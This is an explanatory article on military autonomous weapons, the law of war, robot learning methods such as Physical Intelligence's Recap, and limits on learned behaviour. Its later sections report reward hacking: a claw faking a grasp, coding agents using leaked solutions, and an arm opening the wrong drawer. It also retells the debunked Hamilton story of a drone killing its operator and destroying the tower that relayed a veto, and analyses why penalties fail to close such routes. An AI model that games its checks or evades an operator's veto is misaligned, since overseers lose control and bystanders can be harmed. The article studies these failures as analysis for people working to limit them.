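# Robots that learn, and the attempt to limit military robots by ethics software and by law

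## What military robots decide, and the law they must meet

Military robots are uncrewed machines that can sense their surroundings and react to them. Armed forces use them for tasks such as surveillance, bomb disposal and attack. In Iraq and Afghanistan, people mostly steered them by remote control, but a few weapons have picked their own targets for decades, and many robots now learn from data what programmers once wrote out as instructions. The law of war (formally international humanitarian law) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Robots that choose targets or learn their behavior raise a problem for this law because whoever launches an attack has to judge whether it is lawful. Engineers and governments have proposed software that stops a robot from using force unlawfully, and rules that bind the people who build and use it.

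### Remote control, automation and autonomy

A pilot flies an armed drone by remote control. The aircraft may take off or land by itself, but a person looks at the target and decides whether to fire. A landmine is automatic because, once a soldier has laid it, its fuse responds to weight or contact in one fixed way. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is autonomous. Loitering munitions are a cross between a drone and a missile, and they circle until they find something to hit. In *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, an article for the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, Federico Borsari writes that the Harpy can wait over an area for up to nine hours, detect a radar by its emissions and attack it unsupervised. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous and independent".

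An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening, although states still dispute the official wording. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015) put mines and trip wires at the simple end of a scale that runs from automatic through automated to autonomous, and conceded that the scale has no clear boundaries. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, counts mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons" in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. This classification makes sense because the user's uncertainty matters more for the law than the machine's sophistication, and neither the soldier who lays a mine nor the crew that launches a Harpy knows exactly what the weapon will hit, or where, or when.

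### Autonomy without learning, and learning without weapons

The Harpy is an autonomous weapon that cannot learn. A person sets its search area and radio-frequency band beforehand, and it attacks only within both. Borsari therefore considers its behaviour predictable, though some risk to bystanders remains. Air-defence systems can also be autonomous weapons, and most run on simple rule-based software, as the ICRC notes in its questions and answers on military AI. Conversely, a machine that learns need not be an autonomous weapon. A robot arm can learn to handle crockery, and an armed aircraft can navigate with learned software while a person still picks every target. Scharre treats human control over a machine, the machine's complexity and its task as three independent dimensions. Learning makes a machine more complex but does not determine how much control a person has over it.

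Nobody picks the particular target of an autonomous weapon, and if the weapon also learns, nobody wrote the rule by which it picks. The trained model can be so opaque that even its makers struggle to predict or explain what it will do. Borsari found no evidence of self-learning, fully autonomous weapons in combat, but he was writing soon after the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2023, almost three years ago.

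### How a robot learns

A robot learns a control policy, a function that maps its sensor readings to its next action. Engineers have two main ways of producing one, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes by what guides the training. Imitation learning uses expert demonstrations, and reinforcement learning uses a reward signal.

In imitation learning, people record themselves doing the task, and a training program adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict what the operator did at each recorded moment, such as how far they turned the wheel when the camera showed a particular image. According to *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, the approach is attractive because nobody has to design a score for good behaviour,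 and because the robot runs fewer risks when it does not have to explore. The main weakness is what the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls covariate shift. If an operator always demonstrates driving in the middle of the lane, the trained policy will still drift a little because it only approximates the operator's actions, and the camera will then show the road from an angle that no demonstration covered. The policy's next output is worse, the drift grows, and errors accumulate until the vehicle is in a situation quite unlike its training data.

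In reinforcement learning the robot practises by trial and error, and training makes the actions that led to a higher score more likely. Formally, the aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number, usually just below one, that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces. Someone has to write the reward, but no one needs to know the correct behaviour beforehand. Feedback from a real robot can be late or incomplete, and training takes very many attempts, so engineers commonly start in simulation before moving to the real machine, as *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) explains.

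Whichever method they use, developers can either freeze the policy before the robot enters service or let it keep changing in the field, which is called learning in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this distinction for aircraft in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, where it calls the two kinds "learned" and "learning" AI and wants separate safety methods for each. With a frozen policy, designers can do the safety work during design and validation, according to a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. A policy that keeps changing "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", as the FAA puts it in a passage reprinted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Test results apply only to the version of the policy that was tested, and after a month of learning in use the robot runs a different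 one.

States must conduct a legal review of a new weapon before fielding it, to check that their forces can use it lawfully. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC holds that they must conduct another whenever learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. If those functions can change during an attack, the ICRC considers the weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful under existing law. A new review seems workable for a software update every few months, but it is hard to see how it could work for a munition that learns during a nine-hour flight.

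### Change of conditions

A frozen policy can still fail, because the situations a robot meets may differ from those in its training data. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran each model on 40 simulated object-handling tasks, first in clean conditions and then with one of 22 disturbances at one of three strengths. Across 93,800 trials, the models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of the clean rate on average.

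For anyone who has to approve a robot, a model's success in clean conditions was a poor guide to its performance under disturbance. Two models each succeeded 95% of the time in clean conditions, but only 57% and 50% of the time under disturbance. Some failures were also abrupt. One model kept about 60% of its clean success under mild motion blur but 2% under strong blur, so a test under mild blur would have given little warning.

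These were simulations. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared simulated with real robots on five tasks and found that simulation did not reproduce the real robots' exact success rates but did reproduce the overall trends across disturbances. High robustness scores may also be misleading. One model performed almost as well when its instructions were replaced with random words, and the researchers suspect that it had been ignoring the instructions.

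Better training can help robots cope with many disturbances, though so far not all of them. In a different set of tests, the model in *CoTinyVLA* (2026) completed 90.8% of 2,402 disturbed tasks. Its developers attribute its tolerance of reworded instructions to training it on paraphrases. But it completed only 58.3% of tasks when the robot started from an unfamiliar position, and no rival model exceeded 52.6% on those tasks.

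None of these robots carried a weapon, so the percentages can't be applied exactly to a missile's seeker, though the effect is probably in the same direction. In war, there is also an opponent who gains by causing the disturbance. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) and other deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than comparable machines in peacetime.

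### Three duties and one truck

The rules on conducting attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the ICRC casebook, customary law contains parallel rules that apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. Three duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians.

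Now imagine a utility truck standing beside a clinic. Ten minutes ago it was carrying soldiers.

Under the principle of distinction, the truck is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank makes that contribution by its nature, but the truck does so only while it is in military use, so somebody has to know whether it is going back for more soldiers or its owner has reclaimed it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, gives a similar example of a bus that carries troops and reverts to civilian use before the strike. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. Somebody also has to know who is in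 the truck, because wounded soldiers who are out of the fight are protected, and a truck beside a clinic could plausibly be carrying them.

Proportionality requires other facts. An attacker must estimate how many people are in the clinic, whether the blast would reach them, and whether the strike would cut off the clinic's electricity, since indirect harm also counts if an attacker could reasonably foresee it. The attacker must then weigh the expected harm against the military value of destroying the truck, which depends on the battle around it. A truck bringing the last anti-tank missiles to a contested bridge is a far more valuable target than the same truck bringing blankets to a rear depot, and an overhead camera may not show the difference.

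Precautions depend on what else the attacker could do. Somebody must know whether the attacker can take a closer look, use a smaller munition or give a warning in time, whether the truck is likely to drive away from the clinic in a few minutes, and whether anyone could still call off the strike if a patient walked out.

A drone pilot can at least try to find these things out about a particular truck. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which targets it will strike, and so must judge in advance every strike it might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active. The ICRC therefore wants to limit such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. It warns that a weapon built to hunt soldiers' utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

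Borsari is less worried about the absence of a person. He argues that it need not be a problem if the weapon relies on the same information and the same firm rules that an operator would have had, and cannot override those rules. The disagreement is about whether a weapon can meet that condition. It plausibly can for a radar in an empty desert, but not for the truck, at least today, because the weapon's sensors miss much of what an operator would want to know about the clinic and the battle.

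### Software limits and rules on people

Some limits are built into the robot. The best-known proposal is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, software that blocks a lethal action unless it satisfies coded legal constraints. The Harpy's preset area and frequency band are a much cruder limit of the same sort. Other limits, such as legal reviews, a commander's orders and treaties, apply to people. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would restrict others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

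Legal and engineering limits on weapons overlap. Part of a 1907 convention on sea mines required mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them, which governments could achieve only through engineering. However, the ICRC rejects letting an engineered safeguard replace a person's duty. In its view, a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

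Four questions help to judge a limit of either kind.

1. Can someone write it so that a machine or an official can apply it? "Hold fire outside this grid square" is easy to program. "Excessive" is another matter, and the ICRC maintains that such legal judgements resist reduction to a formula. An official can work with a vague word, which gives rules on people an advantage here, but two officials may then reach opposite answers. States already disagree about whether to weigh military advantage strike by strike or across an attack as a whole.

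2. Can anyone detect the facts it turns on? A radar gives itself away by transmitting. Surrender is far harder to recognise, since a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look alike to a sensor. Even people differ over the signs: some states take a white flag to mean surrender, and others take it as a request to talk.

3. Does it still hold after the system learns or conditions change? A fixed boundary on the search area can survive any amount of retraining, provided that it sits outside the learned policy. A limit that relies on learned recognition inherits the errors of that recognition. If fog makes the software classify a civilian truck as a troop carrier, the instruction to fire only at troop carriers protects nobody.

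4. Will its users keep it in force, and can others check? Landmines offer some evidence. States restricted them in 1980, added fencing, monitoring and limits on working life in 1996, and most then decided that this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The number of victims has fallen steeply since, but some military powers will not give the mines up before their adversaries do. Checking on autonomy may be harder still. A UN panel reported that a Turkish munition, the Kargu-2, might have attacked autonomously in Libya in 2020. Borsari notes that the panel had no evidence of the mode in which it was operating, and that the manufacturer replied that a human operator has to authorise each engagement. The wreckage of such a munition would not necessarily settle the matter.

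## How robots learn from their own practice: Physical Intelligence's π*0.6

Whether a limit on a robot survives retraining depends on what the retraining changes. One well-documented example of retraining is π\*0.6, a model for controlling robot arms that the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced in November 2025. It folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso, and its developers improved it partly by training it on its own attempts. The method isn't specific to household chores, but it needs a robot that already succeeds at the task some of the time and a person who can tell whether each attempt succeeded.

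### From camera images to movements

π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the current interest in such models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could already process images and trained it to generate robot actions directly. A network of this kind has learned from the internet what a cup looks like before it ever controls a gripper.

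It still needs robot data to learn how to pick up the cup. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers once trained models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes in which people steered a robot by remote control. They now use tens of thousands of hours of data from many robots, along with videos of people, simulations and the robots' own attempts.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, built their model on Google's Gemma 3, a network with about four billion weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. To generate movements, they added a component with 860 million weights. Their test robot has two arms and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. If the instruction is "make me an espresso", the model first outputs a subtask in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup". It then outputs a short sequence of joint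 angles and gripper commands, which the arms carry out at 50 per second.

### The training loop

Physical Intelligence wrote in *π\*0.6* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, that demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that making it succeed every time is very hard. The obstacle is covariate shift, in which the robot drifts into situations that no demonstration covered. A robot's own attempts contain many of those situations, but a network that copied the attempts would also copy the mistakes. The developers therefore needed a way to separate the good parts of a flawed attempt from the bad ones. Their method, called Recap, works as follows.

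1. The developers train the network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then train it further on demonstrations of the one task they want it to master.
2. The robot attempts that task hundreds of times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong, which produces a recording of how to recover.
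3. The developers train a second, smaller network, the value function, on all the data for the task. From the camera images and the instruction, it estimates how well the attempt is going, measured by how many steps remain until success.
4. A program calculates the advantage of each action, which is the outcome minus what the value function had expected.
5. The developers retrain the main network on all the data, good and bad. Each action now comes with a short text label, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot later works on its own, its software always supplies the positive label.

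Steps 2 to 5 make up one round, which the developers can repeat as often as they like. Actions from human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function's estimate. This assumes the corrections are good. Amin and colleagues concede that even experts don't correct consistently and can't do much about subtler matters such as overall speed.

### The advantage of an action

The calculation starts from the reward. In Recap the robot loses one point for every step it takes, and a large number of points, $C_{\text{fail}}$, if the attempt fails:

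$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The robot therefore scores best by succeeding quickly. Nothing else counts, so the score is only as good as the labellers' idea of success.

The value function's estimate $V(o_t)$ is the total reward it expects from the situation $o_t$ until the end of the attempt. The advantage of an action $a_t$ compares that estimate with what happened over the next $N$ steps:

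$$A(o_t, a_t) = \left[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N})\right] - V(o_t)$$

The bracket contains the points the robot collected plus a new estimate of the points still to come. Amin and colleagues looked 50 steps ahead when they trained the model for a particular task.

Suppose the robot is about to grasp the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. The value function expects another 400 steps, so $V(o_t) = -400$. Fifty steps later the robot has lost 50 points. If it has a good grip, the new estimate might be 320 remaining steps, and the advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = +30$. The robot is 30 steps ahead of expectations. If it has gripped the handle at a bad angle, the estimate might be 420 remaining steps, and the advantage is $-50 - 420 + 400 = -70$. (The real software rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0.)

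A bad grip may not cause visible trouble until much later, when the robot tries to lock the portafilter into the machine. Engineers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of tracing a result back to the action that caused it. The value function helps because its training data include other attempts in which a bad grip led to a long struggle or a failure. Its estimate can therefore drop at the moment of the grasp, which identifies the grasp, rather than the insertion, as the mistake.

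The developers set the threshold for the "positive" label separately for each task, rather than fixing it at zero, so that about 40% of the data from each round counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they raised the threshold until only about 10% did.

A small calculation shows why the labels change the robot's behaviour. Say that in one situation 70% of the recorded attempts used grasp A and 30% used grasp B. Grasp A earned the positive label 20% of the time and grasp B 80% of the time. Among the positively labelled examples, the share of grasp B is

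$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.20} \approx 63\%$$

If the network has learned these proportions accurately, it will use grasp B about 63% of the time when it receives the positive label, up from 30%. It can't use a grasp C that neither the robot nor an operator has tried. Recap relies on randomness in the robot's movements and on human corrections to introduce new movements.

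### What practice changed

Amin and colleagues compared each finished model with an earlier version that had learned the task only from demonstrations. They measured success rate and throughput, meaning successes per hour.

| Task and time limit | Attempts used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 unaided in each of two rounds | Success above 90% after the first round; throughput up 50% after the second |
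| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections, in one round | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved, with success above 90% |
| Cardboard boxes, 600 seconds | 600 unaided, 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Throughput fell at first, then doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
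| One T-shirt that must end up collar upwards, 200 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 97% success |

The company also filmed long runs in which the robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home that was new to it, and assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory.

These are large gains from a few hundred attempts per task, but two of the claims need care. Physical Intelligence wrote in its announcement that practice had more than doubled both the success rate and the throughput for espresso. The success rate claim doesn't fit the paper. If failures roughly halved and ended below 10%, the robot must have been succeeding around 80% of the time before it practised, so its success rate could not have doubled. The paper's main text also presents the collar test as learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections,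 so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own practice.

In July 2026 the team presented a revised version of the paper, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), at a robotics conference. It adds a test in which the team trained a model only on demonstrations and corrections, leaving out the robot's unaided attempts. This model was worse at folding T-shirts and shorts, which is decent evidence that practice contributes something human teaching does not. The team also says it evaluated each model in the same setting in which it had practised, so the results reveal little about how the robot would cope with different conditions.

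### The people in the loop

Learning from experience still required human work. People put the laundry back in the basket after each attempt, and operators stood by to take over. Raters judged every attempt on several measures of quality, which the team combined into one label. Amin and colleagues list all of this work among the system's limitations.

People also decide when the robot changes. Its weights stay fixed while it works, and the developers retrain it after collecting a batch of attempts. By the definitions used for aircraft, π\*0.6 is thus a series of frozen policies and does not learn in use. But the intervals between versions can be short. A round of retraining took an average of about 200 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, and individual runs took between 20 and 520 hours. Eight chips in parallel would finish an average round in about a day.

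The published algorithm contains no test that a new version must pass before it takes over the robots. The developers choose the number of rounds, and each new version collects the data for the next. In the box experiment, the version with the lower throughput therefore collected the second batch of data. This was harmless, and even useful, in research with cardboard boxes, but a developer of anything more dangerous would have to add such a test.

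AI systems can now do some of the developers' work too. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a set-up in which AI coding agents run the experiments on real two-armed robots. Once the environment is in place, the agents choose whether to use imitation, reinforcement learning or a control program they write themselves. They reached high success rates sooner when they had more robots and more computing power.

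### Fleets and simulators

A bigger experiment followed in October 2026, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 96 two-armed robots simultaneously practised packing a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box. They began with a policy that people had trained through demonstrations and corrections, which succeeded 79.2% of the time. After the robots pooled their practice, the policy succeeded in 98.3% of 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. People steering the robots by remote control succeeded 75.0% of the time.

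This method has no value function. When an attempt fails, a program takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. Training then uses the matching moments more often. Yu and colleagues tried Recap on the phone task and got only 75.0%, but they ran a single round of their own version, so the comparison is weak evidence of what Physical Intelligence could achieve.

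Once the fleet had started, nobody demonstrated tasks or corrected the robots, but operators still labelled each attempt, reset the table and watched for danger. Each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, which for 96 robots comes to 24 labels and 24 resets a minute. The method no longer needs skilled teachers at this stage, but the need for people to label attempts and reset tables grows with the fleet.

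The fleet also came much closer than π\*0.6 to learning while in use. The robots received new versions of the policy during the run, and different robots could be using different versions at once. A description of how a robot behaved that afternoon would therefore have to specify which robot and what time.

Physical Intelligence has been reducing the practice that each task needs. In March 2026, it published a reinforcement learning method that improves precise movements with a few hours of data. In April it announced *π0.7* (2026), a single general model that, according to the company, performs as well as models fine-tuned for one task. The company also trains its models on data from partners. When it added data from Weave, a robot maker, to its pre-training, people had to intervene half as often per load of laundry.

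Since October 2026 the company has also offered a trial service through which customers fine-tune its models and run their robots from its servers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) advertises that the company can update the underlying models rapidly. This is convenient for a packaging firm, but it complicates limits on a robot's behaviour, because the organisation responsible for the robot may not be the one that changes the underlying network.

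Practice in simulation would remove most of the manual work. A program can instantly reset a virtual table and check whether the plug is in the socket, and nothing breaks when a virtual robot drops the coffee. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robot learning will follow the same path as language models, with imitation on a huge scale followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. That may well happen, but simulated cloth and liquids only approximate real ones, so researchers still have to check that a policy practised in simulation works on a real robot.

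### A rule without a line of code

The collar test shows how developers put a rule into such a system. They wanted shirts to end up with the collar facing upwards, so they counted attempts that ended with the collar down as failures and retrained the network. The robot then got the collar right 97% of the time. The rule isn't written anywhere in the robot's control software. Whatever produces this behaviour is spread over nearly five billion weights, so an inspector can't look up the rule, read its exceptions or check that it is still there after the next round of training.

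Two parts of the system produce output that a person can follow. The network outputs its next subtask in words, but "pick up the coffee cup" doesn't explain why the gripper approaches from the left. The value function's estimates show where an attempt went wrong, and in the published examples they drop when the robot makes a mistake. But the value function is used only for training, so the finished robot runs without it. *ENPIRE* is a partial exception, because a coding agent writes the control program as text that a person can at least read.

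For the rest, an inspector has to run trials and count failures. The 98.3% in the phone test means two failures in 120 trials. That result is compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.5% and 6%, by the statistical method Yu and colleagues use for their error bars. To be 95% confident that a robot breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 attempts, an inspector would need about 3,000 attempts without a violation. At 200 seconds each, these would take one robot about a week, running day and night.

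The inspector would then know something about only one set of weights. Recap restarts every round from the original pre-trained network, because the developers found that this prevents drift, so a new version isn't a lightly edited copy of the one before. A new version can also be worse. The box-folding robot slowed after its first round. When Yu and colleagues trained with only eight robots, the policy got worse at two of their five tasks. When they used 16 robots but switched off the search for moments similar to past failures, success at packing phones fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

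Retraining can also alter skills that nobody was trying to change. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, let a general model practise many tasks from a benchmark called MolmoSpaces and then tested it on tasks it had not practised. It improved on those too if the practice was varied enough. Methods that used a learned value function did this without making the model forget earlier skills, while retraining only on successful attempts did not protect those skills in the same way. This spillover is mostly good for users, but it means that inspectors need to test more than the task the developers worked on, since the update may have changed the robot's behaviour on other tasks.

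So each retraining produces a new system, and the tests have to start again. For laundry this is a nuisance at most, because shirts are easy to get and a fleet of 96 robots could make 3,000 attempts in under two hours. Retesting an armed robot is much harder, because nobody can stage 3,000 realistic encounters with a truck beside a clinic, let alone repeat them after every update and before every legal review.

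## Behaviour nobody programmed: the foraging robots of Lausanne

Inspectors can count only the failures they know to look for, and training sometimes produces behaviour that nobody had in mind. A well-known early case comes from Lausanne in Switzerland, where two engineers and an evolutionary biologist bred simulated robots to search for food. The robots stopped giving away where the food was, although no programmer had told them to. Journalists wrongly reported in 2009 that the robots had learned to lie.

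### The experiment

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten robots in a square arena three metres across. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also, without losing points, switch on a blue light that the others could see with their cameras.

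A very small neural network controlled each robot. Its 33 connections joined 11 inputs to three outputs, one for each of the two tracks and one for the light. A string of 264 bits, the robot's "genome", set the strength of those connections. The first generation's genomes were random. After each generation, a program ranked all 1,000 robots, which were divided into 100 groups, and kept the best 200. It then recombined and mutated their genomes to produce the next 1,000. The researchers ran this for 500 generations and repeated the whole process 20 times.

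In a first version, the lights flashed at random, half of the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying near it, blue light became concentrated around the food, and after about ten generations the robots tended to drive towards the light. This was bad for the robots that had arrived first, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

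In the second version the network controlled the light. The robots again began by flashing about half the time wherever they were, but after 52 generations they flashed much less often near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations 61.5% of them never flashed near the food, although 11.2% still did so more than half the time. According to Mitri and colleagues, concealment never became complete because the robots responded less to the light as it became less informative. A robot that still flashed near the food therefore lost little, and the selection against flashing there weakened.

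### Hiding is not lying

Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* and Popular Science (2009) both presented this as robots learning to lie, and Popular Science also reported that the 1,000 robots were divided into 10 groups instead of 100. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, described the design correctly under a headline that made much the same claim. Mitri and colleagues measured how often the robots lit up in different parts of the arena, how much the light revealed about the direction of the food, and how strongly other robots responded to it. The light revealed less as the generations passed, but it remained a weak clue to the food. The change happened between generations, because robots that kept their lights off near food scored better and left more copies of their genomes. Each robot's genome fixed its responses from the start, so no robot learned anything during its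 life.

An earlier experiment by the same laboratory came closer to deception. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied how the program selected robots and whether the members of a group were genetically identical. When it selected unrelated robots by their individual scores, they evolved to light up far from the food, while in 17 of 20 repetitions the others still tended to approach the light. The researchers called this a "deceptive signaling strategy", and these groups collected less food than groups whose lights were disabled. When the program instead selected whole groups of identical robots by their joint score, with the same arena and robot bodies, the robots evolved useful signals, lighting up near the food in 12 repetitions and near the poison in eight.

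### High scores for the wrong thing

The Lausanne robots did the task their score was meant to measure, which was to find food and stay there. When a system instead gets a high score without doing the intended task, machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking.

Developers can easily miss such behaviour. In *CriticHack* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A neural network called Robometer scored each attempt from camera images and the written instruction. Training raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised the rate at which the arm opened the upper drawer instead, from 14.1% to 25.0%. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of attempts before training to 24.2% after it.

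The mathematics is fairly simple. Training of this kind aims for a high score while staying close to the old policy, and the best policy under that compromise is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt, $r(\tau)$ is its score, and a large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one. So under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average of all attempts. Robometer gave successful attempts 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures got nowhere near any drawer, so both outcomes were bound to become more common. A judge that can detect a destroyed vehicle but cannot distinguish whose it was would presumably have the same effect on a weapon.

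Human judges can make similar mistakes. *π\*0.6* relies on people to label each attempt. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), researchers have largely not explored how far developers can train a robot against a learned judge before the score stops reflecting how well the robot does the task.

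Software agents do this on a larger scale. During one early training run in *Maco-RL* (2026), 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward on one set of programming tasks used leaked solutions, which the agents found in places such as source-code copies and software caches. The developers sensibly removed the leaks they had identified, but Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that agents often look for another way to cheat when developers block the first.

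### Why a penalty may not fix it

The best-known illustration of that problem is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a London conference in May 2023. In his story, a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final word on each strike. When the operator said no, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

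None of this happened, even in a simulator. Hamilton said afterwards that he had misspoken, and an Air Force spokesperson told Navy Times (2023) that it was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) adds that the idea came from outside the military, though nobody has established from where. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible. The story is not evidence for that, but its logic is worth checking.

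Suppose the drone earns 10 points per site and finds ten sites, and the operator forbids half of the strikes. The drone earns 50 points if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator. If the trainers deduct 60 points for killing the operator, that route yields only 40, but destroying the tower still yields 100. If they deduct 60 points for destroying the tower too, the drone does best by flying behind a hill where the radio signal can't reach it. Each penalty removes one way around the operator's veto, but the drone still has a reason to look for another. The argument assumes that the drone can fire without receiving an answer and that it came across these tactics during training, which requires a simulator in which operators and towers can be attacked.

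A penalty can work if it covers every way of cheating. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a toy world of 25 squares, four of them dirty, in which a cleaning robot earned points for each square that a sensor no longer registered as dirty. The robot learned to put rugs over the dirt and delivered none of it to the bin. Osei then penalised covering dirt, and also picking it up without delivering it. In this small world those are the only two ways to fool the sensor, so

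$$\text{sensor score gained} = \text{dirt delivered} + \text{penalised acts}$$

holds exactly. With the penalty, and with some demonstrations of honest cleaning, the robot stopped using rugs and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. It was holding a third when time ran out. Nobody can write such an equation for a battlefield, because nobody can list all the ways in which a drone might gain points there.

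Even a penalty for a known fault can fail. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward whenever the arm moved a drawer that the instruction did not name, but successful attempts also nudged other drawers and so lost their reward. They fixed this by putting the other drawers back in the simulator after each attempt, redrawing the images and having Robometer score those. The wrong-drawer rate on the real arm was then 10.8%, close to its starting level. This method stops rewarding the wrong action instead of penalising it, but it needs a simulator that keeps track of every object.

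Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that small penalties often leave a policy unsafe, while large ones make it so cautious that it barely does its task. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), some penalties suppressed cheating early in training but failed later.

### A limit on the average

The standard technical remedy is to keep violations out of the score and give them a limit of their own. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual form, the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to work by Altman in 1999:

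$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, where the cost might be one point for each violation of a rule, and $d$ is the limit. A common way to solve the problem is to maximise $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$ and to adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Engineers choose how many violations to accept, and the program works out the penalty $\lambda$. They still have to define a violation, so the method does not protect a tower that nobody thought of.

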